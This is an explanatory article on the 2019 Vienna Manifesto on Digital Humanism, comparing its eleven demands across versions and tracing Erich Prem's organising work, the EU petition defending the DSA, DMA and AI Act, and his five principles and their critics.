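# Erich Prem and the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism

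## The Vienna Manifesto and what it demands

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism is a public statement from May 2019 in which 32 authors, most of them computer scientists, call on governments, universities and their own profession to shape digital technology according to human values. Hannes Werthner, then dean of informatics at TU Wien (the Vienna University of Technology), led the effort. Erich Prem, a Viennese computer scientist, philosopher and consultant, is not listed as an author but became one of the organisers and interpreters of the movement that followed. The movement, called digital humanism, tries to describe, analyse and influence how technology and people shape each other, with the aim of a better society that respects human rights.

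On the manifesto's web page, TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), the organisers claim "over 1000 leaders worldwide" as signatories. In their fifth-anniversary notice, TU Wien's *Public Event* (2024), they more modestly cite "more than 1000 people and many institutions". Individuals and institutions can sign online, so the number of signatories is better evidence of sympathy than of expert endorsement.

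### The workshop of April 2019

The manifesto came out of a workshop that the Faculty of Informatics at TU Wien organised on 4 and 5 April 2019, with support from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), a local research funder, and the city's department for economic affairs, labour and statistics. According to TU Wien's *Summary*, over 100 people attended from universities, government bodies, industry and civil society. Twelve invited speakers gave talks in three sessions, which covered the history and impact of information technology; society, AI and ethics; and possible answers. TU Wien's *Program* lists talks by Mirjam de Bruijn of Leiden University on mobile telephony in Africa, Moshe Vardi of Rice University on the future of work, and James Larus of the Swiss university EPFL on regulating AI.

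In the last hour of the second day, Vardi and Werthner led a discussion of a "Vienna Declaration on Digital Humanism". Participants finished the text together online over the following weeks. On 8 April, Vitt (2019), in *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, already described the manifesto as published and quoted its motto as "Put humankind at the centre of our work!" The May text does not contain those words, so Vitt was presumably working from a draft.

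All twelve speakers are on the list of authors. Eight of the 32 worked at TU Wien, and every affiliation on the list is European or American. (Prem (2024), in *Principles of digital humanism*, counted 31 authors, perhaps because two names share a line on the web page.)

Werthner described the manifesto's origins to the media theorist Gunther Reisinger (2024) in *Digital Humanism*. A 2018 book on digital humanism by Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld helped prompt it, as did discussions with an international advisory board Werthner had set up, whose members were uneasy about how much computer science was changing the world. Hans Akkermans, a professor in Amsterdam, suggested writing a manifesto. Werthner called the result an "outcry" aimed equally at people in power and computer scientists, and conceded that it mostly reached people who already agreed with it.

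Vardi wrote in a July 2019 column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, that "a deep sense of frustration" had motivated the meeting and that its goal was to raise questions rather than answer them. He also recalled the Asilomar conference of 1975, where some 140 biologists, lawyers and physicians drew up voluntary safety guidelines for work on recombinant DNA. The comparison is slightly generous to Vienna, because the Asilomar participants wrote rules for a particular kind of laboratory work, whereas the Vienna group wrote general principles for a whole industry and much of public life.

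Vienna had its own interest in digital humanism and had commissioned a study of it in 2018, before the workshop, according to Mayer and Strassnig's *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (2020). In the final report, *Akteure, Instrumente und Themen für eine Digital Humanism Initiative in Wien* (2019), Strassnig, Mayer and colleagues argued that the city wanted to become Europe's digital capital and needed a distinctive story, because there was no demand for another peripheral Silicon Valley. They expected the manifesto to carry that story abroad. Two of the report's four writers, Michael Strassnig and Michael Stampfer of the WWTF, also co-wrote the manifesto. The manifesto was therefore both a protest by scientists and part of Vienna's effort to promote itself. That does not weaken its demands, but it helps to explain why a text about global technology draws on Viennese history.

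### The argument

The manifesto opens with a quotation from Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web: "The system is failing." It then lists several harms: a few companies monopolise the web, social media drive extremist opinions and behaviour, filter bubbles and echo chambers cut people off from one another's version of the truth, privacy is disappearing, and digital surveillance is spreading. Berners-Lee's complaint was narrower, and the fuller quotation in Strassnig and colleagues' WWTF report shows that he was criticising an advertising model that runs on clickbait. The manifesto gives no data for the harms it lists, and at least one was disputed at the time, since the WWTF report's bibliography includes Dubois and Blank's paper *The echo chamber is overstated*.

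The Vienna Manifesto describes technology and people as co-evolving, which means that they change each other and neither is fully in control. In its account, digital technology both creates and threatens jobs, produces and destroys wealth, and improves and damages the environment. It also shifts power and blurs the line between human and machine.

The Vienna Manifesto says that machines already surpass people at many tasks in speed, precision and even analytic deduction. It concludes that it is time to combine humanistic ideals with critical thought about technological progress, and it places itself in the tradition of humanism and the Enlightenment. It does not say which ideals it means, a gap that Prem later pointed out.

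The manifesto's eleven demands depend mostly on its claim that technology carries values. The manifesto states that digital systems "do not emerge from nowhere". People make choices when they build them, some openly and some without noticing, and those choices bring in norms, economic interests and assumptions about how the world is or should be. Many of these choices stay hidden inside software. If this is right, it makes sense to demand change, because the choices could have been different, and to speak of responsibility, because people made them. A reader who thinks that technology develops by its own logic will find little use for the demands.

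The Vienna Manifesto draws its method for shaping technology from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who gathered in Vienna between the world wars and wanted philosophy to meet the standards of logic and science. It takes "critical rational reasoning" and the habit of working across disciplines from the Circle. Strassnig and colleagues drew on the same heritage in their advice to the city, along with "Red Vienna", the interwar municipal government with its social programmes.

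The manifesto's central sentence is that people must shape technologies according to human values and needs "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". Taken literally, this conflicts with co-evolution, since two things that evolve together shape each other whether anyone allows it or not. The German version avoids the problem by adding the word "nur" (only). The text reprinted by Werthner (2026) in *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus* has "anstatt nur zuzulassen" (instead of only allowing), which leaves room for influence in both directions. The German is probably the better guide to what the group meant.

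### The eleven demands

The manifesto ends with eleven points, headed "core principles" in English and *Kernforderungen* ("core demands") in German. The German word fits better because nearly all of them are calls for someone to act. The original uses plain bullets; the numbers and groups below were added for orientation.

| Group | Demand | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy and rights | 1. Design digital technologies to promote democracy and inclusion, with special efforts to overcome present inequalities | Practitioners who design systems, by implication |
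| Democracy and rights | 2. Put privacy and freedom of speech at the centre, and alter social media and online platforms to protect them better | The signatories themselves; platform companies, by implication |
| Regulation and market power | 3. Establish effective rules and laws, on the basis of broad public debate, to ensure accurate predictions, fairness and equality, accountability and transparency in software | Governments and legislators |
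| Regulation and market power | 4. Intervene with technology monopolies, restore competition and do not leave all decisions to markets | Regulators and governments |
| Human decisions | 5. Keep decisions that could affect individual or collective human rights in human hands, hold the deciders accountable, and use automated systems only as support | Anyone who takes such decisions, in public office or in business |
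| Research and education | 6. Bring computer science together with the social sciences, the humanities and other sciences | Universities and researchers |
| Research and education | 7. Recognise the special responsibility of the places that produce new knowledge and critical thought | Universities |
| Research and education | 8. Engage openly with society and reflect on one's own approach, while defending freedom of thought and science | Academic and industrial researchers |
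| Research and education | 9. Accept shared responsibility for the impact of information technology, and understand that no technology is neutral | Practitioners everywhere |
| Research and education | 10. Develop curricula that combine the humanities, the social sciences and engineering | Universities, by implication |
| Research and education | 11. Teach computer science and its effects on society as early as possible | Schools, and the governments that run them |

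Six of the eleven points concern research, professional conduct and education. The signatories ask more of their own community than of any other, in keeping with Werthner's description of an outcry directed partly inwards. They ask less of the large platform companies. Although the diagnosis is largely about these companies' products, no demand names them as the party that must act. The Vienna Manifesto calls on regulators to intervene with monopolies and says that platforms "need to be altered", but does not say by whom.

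Even that last phrase is missing from some copies. It appears in the second demand in TU Wien's PDF, *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), and in the reprint in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, a book of essays edited by Werthner, Prem and colleagues (2022). On the web page, the demand ends with the sentence that puts privacy and free speech "at the center of our activities", so it binds only the people who sign the manifesto.

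Other versions also differ in strength, so anyone citing the manifesto for a precise commitment needs to know which text the wording comes from. The German text omits accurate predictions from the third demand, and in the fifth it requires decision makers to be *haftbar*, which has the legal sense of "liable", where the English has "accountable". EUDHIT, an EU-funded project on digital humanism that Prem coordinates, later wrote a plain-language *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, which heads the fourth demand "Break up unhealthy tech monopolies". Breaking up a company is one of the harshest remedies in competition law, whereas "intervene" could also mean a fine or a duty to share data. The plain version also gives examples for the fifth demand, including policing, welfare and hiring.

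None of the versions sets a deadline, proposes an institution or defines a measure of fairness. The demands for regulation give a general direction but leave others to choose the instruments. Prem found an "academic and political undertone" in the document, which is a fair description because its authors trust in debate, knowledge and universities and offer much less on enforcement.

### Where the phrase came from

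The term "digital humanism" is older than the manifesto and has had several meanings. Lingua, Serrano and colleagues (2024) trace it to the title of a 1995 article by Arthur Kroker on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, although Kroker used only "technological humanism" in the body of the article.

The first developed concept of digital humanism is French and appears in Milad Doueihi's *Pour un humanisme numérique* (2011). Doueihi, a historian of religions, presented digital humanism as the result of a convergence between a complex cultural heritage and a technology that had become a place of social life. He built on the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had distinguished an aristocratic humanism in the Renaissance, which rediscovered the texts of antiquity, a bourgeois one in the nineteenth century, which turned to the cultures of the East, and a democratic one in the twentieth, which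 took in all human cultures. Doueihi added digital humanism as a fourth. He argued chiefly that digital technology has become a culture, and he offered no programme for regulating it.

In 2015 the consulting firm Gartner used the phrase "digital humanism" for a business philosophy that puts people before automation, but Strassnig and colleagues judge that this usage never caught on. The phrase reached Vienna in 2017 through the MAK, the city's museum of applied arts, which showed an "exhibition manifesto" from 21 June to 1 October. MAK's *What Do We Want?* (2017) describes it as 11 questions with 119 answers about the human future in the digital age. The subtitle was *Dimensions of a New Digital Humanism*. Some of the answers were playful ("Yes, we can imagine a superintelligence falling in love with us"), and the curators wanted their humanism to cover coexistence with future machines of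 superhuman intelligence, a subject the 2019 manifesto does not address.

Nida-Rümelin, a German philosopher, and Weidenfeld published *Digitaler Humanismus: An Ethics for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. The Vienna group acknowledges this book as its source for the term "digital humanism". In the preface to their own book, Werthner and colleagues credit the pair with introducing the phrase to the German-speaking world, though the MAK had used it a year earlier. They also distinguish digital humanism from the digital humanities, which study culture and society by digital means.

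Lingua and colleagues conclude that Viennese digital humanism does not stem directly from Doueihi. That holds for Werthner's own account, but the Viennese work was not completely separate from Doueihi's. Strassnig and colleagues discuss him at length, and their summary for the city defines digital humanism almost exactly as he does, as the recognition that today's technology is a culture.

Prem writes that digital humanism was coined in May 2019 "as a name for the initiative and movement". A footnote cites earlier uses of the phrase by Doueihi and in the Vienna exhibition, so the date applies only to its use as the initiative's name. Even that use is slightly older, since the April workshop already had "Digital Humanism" in its title.

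## What part Prem had in the manifesto and the initiative

As far as the published record shows, Erich Prem did not write the Vienna Manifesto or speak at the workshop of April 2019. TU Wien does not list him as an author. The Digital Humanism Initiative, the international network run from TU Wien that grew out of the manifesto, names sixteen people on its *Speakers* page for the workshop. That is four more than gave talks in the programme, and all sixteen became authors. Prem may still have attended the workshop or commented on a draft, but neither list would show that.

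It is unknown whether Prem signed the manifesto. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Supporters* page gives a total of 1,269 signatures but names only the ten most recent signatories and fifteen institutions. Neither Prem nor his company is listed. He has spent years promoting the text, so it seems likely that he signed early, but that is a guess.

### From AI research to consulting

Prem came to digital humanism from artificial intelligence and philosophy. According to *Erich Prem*, a speaker's biography from the Digital Humanism Initiative, he has a doctorate from TU Wien, another in epistemology (the theory of knowledge) from the University of Vienna, and an MBA. According to a second biography from the initiative, his technical doctorate was in artificial intelligence, and he did research at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) and at the AI laboratory of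 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Prem now runs eutema, a Viennese consultancy that advises on research and innovation strategy. According to ERATO, a University of Turin site that lists him as a board member, he has also coordinated EU projects and often evaluates research projects for the European Commission. People usually supply such biographies themselves, but university pages confirm his academic posts. TU Wien's *Erich Prem* page lists him as an external lecturer, and the University of Vienna's *Erich Prem* page shows that he taught a course on data ethics and law there in summer 2024.

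Prem had worked with Werthner well before 2019. He lectured at TU Wien's Informatics Innovation Center, and in 2014 he, Werthner and B. Hofreiter published a paper on the centre's design and first experiences. This may explain how a consultant from outside the faculty came to join the work soon after the manifesto, but it does not show that he contributed to the manifesto itself.

### Committees and books

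Prem's first documented role came eighteen months after the manifesto, when he sat on the programme committee of the third Workshop on Digital Humanism in November 2020. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Committee* page for that workshop lists 26 members, with Werthner as chair. Fourteen had co-written the manifesto. Prem and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose book had given the group its name, were among the twelve who had not. Four people from TU Wien formed a separate organising committee.

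He also belongs to the Digital Humanism Initiative's steering committee, which has 38 members and is led by the computer scientist Stefan Woltran, according to the Initiative's *Committee* page. He is not in the management team, whose eight members all work at TU Wien. Because the committee is so large, the Initiative's statements are not necessarily Prem's own.

Prem's role as an editor is clearer. He edited *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, the essay collection that reprints the manifesto, with Werthner, Edward A. Lee of Berkeley and Carlo Ghezzi of the Politecnico di Milano. He is the only one of the four who did not co-write the manifesto. TU Wien dates the book to 2022 and the University of Vienna to 2021, probably because the electronic edition came out first. The essays apply the general argument to particular industries and to society at large. For example, Peter Knees, who co-wrote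 the manifesto, wrote about music streaming and asked whether technology was scaling up systems that were already broken.

In 2022 the Initiative published a *Research, Innovation, and Education Roadmap for Digital Humanism*, edited by Prem, Lynda Hardman, Werthner and Paul Timmers. Prem is listed first, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that he led the work. All four editors had spoken at the fourth workshop, held in March 2022 to work on the roadmap. The Initiative's *Speakers* page for that event lists 35 people, including some from the data company mostly.ai, Vienna's municipal utilities and the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE. The manifesto had already called for new research and teaching. The roadmap's title adds innovation, which is Prem's field as a consultant and the part of the programme that most needs companies to be involved.

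The last of the edited books is *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, a textbook of more than 600 pages that TU Wien dates to 2023 and the University of Vienna to 2024. Prem is one of seven editors. The names after Werthner's are in alphabetical order here, so their order doesn't show how the editors divided the work. The book supports the manifesto's tenth demand, for interdisciplinary curricula, by giving lecturers material to teach from. One chapter, by Martina Lindorfer of TU Wien, covers surveillance and the need to protect privacy.

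Editors select and shape what other people write, so the books are better evidence of Prem's standing in the movement than of his opinions. He expressed his opinions in his own articles and talks, for the general public as well as academics. The University of Vienna's list for 2022 and 2023 includes a piece in the Austrian daily Der Standard, a podcast interview and an appearance on a radio station in Bogotá.

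### The Association and EUDHIT

Politicians took up digital humanism quickly. Prem noted in his 2024 article that the Austrian coalition agreement of 2020 listed it as a topic, and that the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed a "Poysdorf Declaration on Digital Humanism" in June 2021. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund opened its first call for funding on the subject the same year. Ministries and funders now needed a contact for digital humanism, and Prem's later roles largely meet that need.

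Prem chairs the Association for Digital Humanism (*Verein zur Förderung des digitalen Humanismus*). The Association had been active for three years by July 2024, according to digitalerhumanismus.business' *Ideen und Forderungen für das Regierungsprogramm 2025-2029* (2024), a list of demands for the next Austrian government. The paper gave the Association a central role in putting digital humanism into practice. The paper's first demand was for an ethics council to support the federal government, together with an ethics service for businesses and citizens.

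The Association also runs a national platform for digital humanism with money from FFG, the Austrian research promotion agency. FFG's *DigHum Plattform* (2025) lists the term as October 2024 to September 2026 and the Association as the only partner. The platform was meant to keep Austrian researchers and organisations informed about each other's projects, help them agree on common positions towards research policy, and pass ideas on to companies. This is more lobbying and coordination than research, and it needs an organisation not tied to one university.

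In June 2026 Prem led a three-day conference at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, for which more than 120 experts had registered. In the Association's press release, APA-OTS's *Digitaler Humanismus gibt Orientierung für Europas digitale Zukunft* (2026), he argued that digital humanism aims to shape technological progress, not reject it. The organisers used the conference to announce a Center for Digital Humanism Vienna, which four universities are founding with support from the city and the federal government. Its designated director is Knees, not Prem, according to the city's release, APA-OTS's *Neues Center for Digital Humanism Vienna stärkt Wien als internationale Hauptstadt* (2026). The universities will control the centre, though it plans to work closely with the Association.

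Prem's largest undertaking is EUDHIT (European Digital Humanism Initiative). Despite its name, it is separate from the Digital Humanism Initiative, and it runs only from May 2025 to October 2027, according to KInIT, a Slovak AI research institute that takes part. It grew out of a call for proposals in the EU's research programme. According to a summary on the Slovenian government's website, the EU wanted a network across disciplines, recommendations for closing gaps in current practice, and indicators to track progress on its declaration on digital rights and principles. DevelopmentAid, a site that lists funding opportunities, gives the call's budget as 1.5 million euros. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists EUDHIT as a "coordination and support action", a type of grant for networking and guidance rather than original research.

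In his 2026 lecture *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, Prem listed twelve partners. His own consultancy, eutema, comes first, followed by TU Wien. The others include the Bavarian digital research institute bidt, the Dutch and Spanish research organisations TNO and TECNALIA, IEEE and the International Labour Organization. CORDIS describes the coordinating organisation as a small or medium-sized company in Vienna, which matches eutema.

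The plain-language version of the manifesto is the clearest finished product, and anyone can download it in English or German. It is also the closest Prem comes to having written a manifesto text, although EUDHIT names no individual writers. Besides sharpening the wording on monopolies, it drops the references to the Vienna Circle and the humanist tradition, which mean little to most readers. It also improves the third demand. The original calls for regulation to ensure "prediction accuracy", as if one standard applied to all software, whereas the plain version calls for programs accurate enough for their tasks.

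Prem's lecture listed several further outputs:

- indicators that measure digital humanism in states and organisations
- a framework for investors
- an analysis of gaps in EU policy
- a report on generative AI and critical thinking
- a collection of success stories, with an introductory video and online seminars.

He gave no publication dates for these, and some may still be in preparation. In its June 2026 release, the Association still described making progress measurable as an aim of EUDHIT. The success stories are further along, since the partners presented examples at a symposium in October 2025. The Digital Humanism Initiative announced a panel of practitioners for the symposium, including a company that uses AI against online hate. KInIT's *EUDHIT* describes further training and meetings that the institute organises for start-ups and small companies.

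The indicators are the most important of these, because a usable set would supply the measures the manifesto lacks. They could also do harm if companies learned to score well without changing their products, so their value will depend on what they measure.

### The open letter and the petition

Prem's most visible advocacy concerned EU law. In February 2025 the Digital Humanism Initiative started an open letter defending the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and explain their decisions; the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of the largest platforms; and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. The signatories feared that the EU would weaken these laws under political and economic pressure, and they rejected the charge that the laws amount to censorship.

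The letter, reprinted in the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Digital Humanism presented the Open Letter on Wednesday 16 July 2025* (2025), calls on the EU to enforce the DSA and DMA in full and press ahead with the AI Act so that it applies completely in 2026. It also calls on the EU to work with other countries and international organisations on common standards. Finally, it urges the EU to carry out the plans in the reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, two former Italian prime ministers, for closer integration and more investment, which the signatories consider necessary for Europe to control its own technology.

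This is far more specific than the manifesto, which called for effective laws in 2019 without naming any. The EU had since passed such laws, so the movement turned from demanding rules to defending them. Prem signed the letter for the Association, as the Initiative's published list of signatories shows. The Initiative counts 409 signatures, but the true number is slightly lower because the list includes several duplicates and a test entry. The Initiative does not say who drafted the letter.

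The letter became petition 0710/2025 to the European Parliament. The European Parliament's *Notice to Members* (2025) lists the petitioner as "A. P. (Greek)", acting for the Digital Humanism Initiative, rather than Prem. The Committee on Petitions declared it admissible on 2 July 2025 and asked the Commission for information. On 16 July, Prem presented it to the committee as president of the Association and coordinator of EUDHIT. According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission*, all political parties supported the petition, and the committee forwarded it to the committees on international trade and on the internal market.

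The Commission replied on 8 September. It welcomed the petitioners' support and agreed that claims of censorship under the DSA were "misguided and misleading". It cited 14 open DSA proceedings and the April 2025 decisions that Apple and Meta had broken the DMA. It also said that enforcement did not depend on trade negotiations, including those with the United States.

The Commission's reply was friendly but contained no new commitments, only descriptions of work already under way. The Commission was noticeably less enthusiastic about the AI Act than the petitioners, who had asked it to proceed "forcefully". It promised a "smooth and effective" implementation with rules that are easy to apply. The Initiative called the reply "diplomatic but positive" and sent a counter-response about its remaining concerns.

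In April 2026 the Parliament urged the Commission to enforce the DMA faster and warned against political pressure from outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers demand tougher enforcement of big tech rules*. Prem had asked for something close to this nine months earlier, but the report does not connect the resolution with the petition.

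## Prem's five principles and the kind of humanism they describe

Prem's fullest commentary on the Vienna Manifesto is his 2024 article *Principles of digital humanism*. He wanted to clarify the term "digital humanism", which some people found contradictory and others thought referred to a political movement. He aimed to be objective, but noted that he was "a participant in the digital humanism discussions and meetings".

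Prem drew his five principles from the manifesto, lectures and workshops, and books and a roadmap he had helped to edit. He presents them as a summary of what digital humanists already think, but he did not survey anyone, so it is hard to tell where he is reporting a consensus and where he is proposing one. The principles may not have been entirely his own idea, since he thanks the Vienna Science and Technology Fund for stimulating the debate about them.

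### From eleven demands to five principles

Prem begins by saying that digital technology is changing people. He then demands that it protect people and the environment and strengthen democracy. He argues that this is feasible because people can shape technology, and he ends by saying that machines are not people, a difference he wants to preserve. He does not match these principles to the manifesto's demands, so the pairings below are approximate.

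| Prem's principle | Closest demands in the manifesto | What Prem adds |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technology changes us | None directly, though the preamble describes co-evolution and demand 9 denies that technology is neutral | Effects on young people's bodies and minds; doubt that markets turn innovation into progress |
| It must protect people and the environment | 2 (privacy), 3 (fair and accountable software), 5 (human decisions) | Dignity, the environment, cultural diversity |
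| It should strengthen democracy and society | 1 (democracy and inclusion), 2 (freedom of speech), 4 (monopolies) | Solidarity, meaningful work, companies that own whole markets |
| People can shape it | 3 (effective laws), 9 (practitioners' responsibility) | A reply to the view that technological change is inevitable |
| Machines are not people | 5 (human decisions), loosely | A general claim that people and machines differ fundamentally |

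Prem's largest addition is the environment, which the manifesto mentions in only half a clause. He makes protecting it a requirement but acknowledges that AI's effects are mixed. He cites a lecture by the computer scientist David Rolnick, who explained that AI can help limit climate change and can also raise emissions through its own energy use and its applications in polluting industries. The principle therefore requires protection without providing a way to calculate whether a particular system achieves it.

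The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism calls privacy an essential value for democracy. Prem understands privacy in terms of dignity, as something that belongs to every person even when nobody misuses their data, and concludes that people cannot in principle sign it away by contract. Taken strictly, this would rule out trading personal data for free services, a practice much of the web depends on.

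Prem also wants designers to include other cultures when they decide what a system is for, because a few parts of the world export technology to everyone else. Serrano, Striano and Umbrello (2024), in *Digital humanism as a bottom-up ethics*, consider the manifesto's approach top-down and would rather draw values from dialogue among the people affected. Their objection also applies to Prem's principles, since he derived them from the movement's own texts and meetings.

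Prem moves some way towards the manifesto's critics on market power. *Do we really need a "Digital Humanism"?* (Buongiorno and Chiaramonte 2024) criticises the manifesto's remedy for monopolies, more competition, as a neoliberal answer to a problem of digital capitalism. Prem takes up Philipp Staab's argument that companies such as Apple and Amazon are better described as owners of markets than as monopolists. These companies control who may sell, what sellers pay for access and what information they have. More competition among sellers in Apple's store would leave Apple in control of it. Prem describes the movement's politics as often liberal or social democratic, occasionally "mildly Marxist" and at times conservative.

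Five of the eleven demands have no counterpart among the principles: interdisciplinary research, the special duty of universities, researchers' engagement with society, new curricula and early computer education. Prem has not abandoned them, since he discusses each discipline's contribution at length and wants technology to support broad education. But the manifesto was largely a set of demands that academics made of themselves, while the principles describe what technology should be like, regardless of who makes it.

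The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2024) summarises the movement differently in *A conceptual analysis and an argument*, published in the same volume of the same journal. He divides digital humanism into six components: an image of the human, human control over technology, the alignment of technology with human values, interdisciplinarity and education, community building, and politics. He compares today's digital humanists with Renaissance thinkers, who also built a community through letters and new media. His list is closer than Prem's principles to what the movement does, including much of Prem's own work on workshops and a textbook.

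### Four meanings of humanism

Because the manifesto's authors left their humanist ideals undefined, Prem distinguishes four things that "humanism" could mean.

Historical humanism is concerned with what makes humans special. For Aristotle, it was reason. Thomas Aquinas and Johann Gottfried Herder emphasised language, and more modern thinkers have chosen creativity, or consciousness and the responsibility that comes with it. Prem calls this approach essentialist because it looks for a list of features that define humankind.

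A different tradition goes back to the Greek philosopher Protagoras and makes the human being the measure of all things. Prem notices that much software already does this, but in a bad way, because it measures everything by the individual user, whose attention earns money. Even a social network deals with each user separately, so that "society disappears at the interface". Digital humanists therefore have to take humankind, not the individual customer, as their measure.

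*Humanitas*, the Latin word for kindness or humaneness, concerns how people act towards one another and how technology enables inhuman acts. Prem derives from it a duty of care for the individuals and societies that digital systems affect. He connects this duty with virtue ethics, in which people decide how to act by considering what a wise and decent person would do.

The remaining meaning of humanism is human rights, which are based on human dignity. Prem treats these rights as progress that governments and companies could reverse, and he mentions proposals to extend them, for example by adding a right to a human decision.

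Prem finds care "perhaps better suited" to digital humanism than the classical search for a human essence, because it concerns the relation between people and machines and doesn't require a theory of what people ultimately are. An earlier dispute shows why avoiding such a theory matters. In a 2020 article, Alexander Schmölz tried to give the manifesto a philosophical foundation by defining the human condition through its difference from AI. In a passage quoted in Sutanto's *Kritische Anmerkungen zum Digitalen Humanismus* (2021), Schmölz assigned rational thought and logical operations to the machine and described the postmodern human as relieved of rationality.

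Sutanto objected that this concedes too much. Politics, science and education ought to be reasonable, so if reason belongs to machines, there is a case for handing these fields over to them. A humanism meant to emancipate people from machines would end up letting machines displace them. Sutanto proposed protecting what humans need, such as love, freedom, democracy, community and a search for meaning, instead of looking for what makes them unique. It then matters little whether a person is in some sense a machine, because even someone with pre-programmed choices would have to make them.

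This is close to Prem's idea of care and probably the sturdier foundation, since it does not weaken each time machines acquire another ability.

In his fifth principle, however, Prem moves from care back to "fundamental differences" between humans and machines, which he says technology should not blur. Coeckelbergh describes defining people by what machines are not as a "negative anthropology" and traces the habit back at least to Descartes. "Machines are not people" is a very clear example. Lucci and Osti likewise examine how cultural and historical circumstances shape the picture of the human being that digital humanists take for granted.

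Prem never states which differences he has in mind. His principle is easiest to defend as a moral claim that people are ends in themselves and machines are not. It then follows from dignity and does not require a list of abilities that distinguish people from machines. It still assumes that machines have no interests of their own, an assumption Prem does not argue for.

### Can people shape technology?

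Prem's fourth principle responds to the view that technological change is inevitable. He associates this view with Silicon Valley, where companies present each new product as necessary to stay competitive or to give people what they want. Prem follows Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in arguing that such talk distracts the public from what the companies intend. He also cites the critic Adrian Daub's point that the language of disruption makes slow progress look dangerous and careful judgement look out of date. These arguments explain why companies like the idea of inevitability, but they do not prove it false.

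Edward A. Lee, one of Prem's co-editors, raises a harder challenge from inside the movement. He holds that neither engineers, organisations nor society fully control how technology develops. In an essay quoted by Buongiorno and Chiaramonte, Lee attacks "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from top-down intelligent design, and concludes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee thinks people can still influence the process, much as gentle nudging can turn a supertanker.

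Prem replies that people can have some control without having full control. He uses Lee's comparison with the natural environment, which evolves without human direction even though people farm the land and breed animals. The reply is sound, and breeding is a more encouraging comparison than the supertanker. Breeders have changed whole species by choosing which animals reproduce, without designing any of them. Regulators have a similar kind of power when they decide which products companies may sell.

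Prem and Lee also appear to differ on policy. Prem wants democratic institutions to make the rules and public authorities to enforce them everywhere. As Buongiorno and Chiaramonte read him, Lee thinks more privacy rules could backfire, prefers to educate the public, and considers it naïve to rely on teaching ethics to engineers. Prem reconciles his principle with Lee's account of how technology evolves, but he does not discuss whether Lee's conclusions about regulation fit the manifesto.

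Pezzano (2024), in *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos*, criticises the manifesto from another side. He calls its approach "extroverted" because it asks how people can humanise technology. An "introverted" digital humanist would first ask what technology is making of people, and especially of their minds. Pezzano names three prejudices that stand in the way:

- that people and technologies are separate from the start
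- that people are the users, or even masters, and technologies merely their tools
- that technology may shape the body but leaves the mind untouched.

Pezzano argues that cheap printed books helped create the habits of doubt and independent thought on which Renaissance humanism relied, and that digital media may likewise create the conditions for a different kind of reason and a new humanism. He suggests designing a playable manifesto, because a written one rests on the assumption that public reasoning takes place in text. One of his examples is the racing driver Max Verstappen, who practised an overtaking move in a simulator before using it in a race in 2015. The example shows that simulators can teach a skill, but it is much weaker evidence for a new form of rationality.

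Prem partly meets this criticism, since his first principle is that technology changes people, and he means it literally. But his examples are all harms: short-sightedness, possibly shorter attention spans and a problematic self-image among young users of social media. He doesn't consider whether people might come to think better, or just differently. Pezzano also raises a difficulty for the whole programme, because if technology changes how people reason, the human values meant to guide its design may change too. Prem accepts something like this near the end of his article, calling it unlikely that a digital world can keep precisely the old values, but he leaves open which ones should stay.

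### The case for critical post-humanism

Prem writes that digital humanists are "neither post- nor transhumanists", yet he subtitles his article *A critical post-humanist view*. The two are consistent because "post-humanism" has two senses. Prem rejects super-AI post-humanism, the view that machines will surpass humans and make them obsolete, but he adopts critical post-humanism, which responds to the charges against traditional humanism. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, similarly distinguishes posthumanism as a discourse from the posthuman as a figure within it, which suggests that someone can take part in the discussion without wanting humans to disappear.

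Prem's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Critical post-humanism develops in reaction to criticisms of humanism.
2. Critics charge traditional humanism with excessive individualism, with taking the white European man as its model, and with disregard for animals and the environment.
3. Digital humanists criticise computer science for its focus on the individual, have addressed colonialism and the misrepresentation of women online, and have recently taken up the environment.
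4. Digital humanism is therefore a type of critical post-humanism, despite its "unqualified reference to humanism".

The third step does not hold for the manifesto. TU Wien's 2019 text calls for inclusion and less inequality and mentions collective as well as individual rights, but it contains nothing on colonialism or women and only the half-clause on ecology. Prem's evidence comes from later work, much of it in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. In the preface to that book, quoted by Buongiorno and Chiaramonte, he and the other editors say that digital humanism "certainly has no supremacy or colonial mission" and that it criticises colonial tendencies in today's technology. The movement responded to its critics mostly after the manifesto, and Prem helped bring about that response.

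In the later work, Prem reports the complaint that humanists disregard animals, but none of his principles deals with animals. He wants to protect the environment to keep it liveable and sustainable, which still seems to put human needs first.

The step from answering criticisms to being a post-humanist is also problematic. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte object that digital humanists treat "humanity" as a single category and place it above machines and, implicitly, above the rest of the living world. They prefer the organisation scholar Wanda Orlikowski's idea of "constitutive entanglement". Orlikowski denies that people and technologies exist separately, because bodies, clothes, tools and devices make people what they are, whereas the usual picture of co-evolution treats people and technologies as separate things that influence each other. *Cyber Humanism in Education* (2025) also criticises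 digital humanism for keeping humans and technologies conceptually apart.

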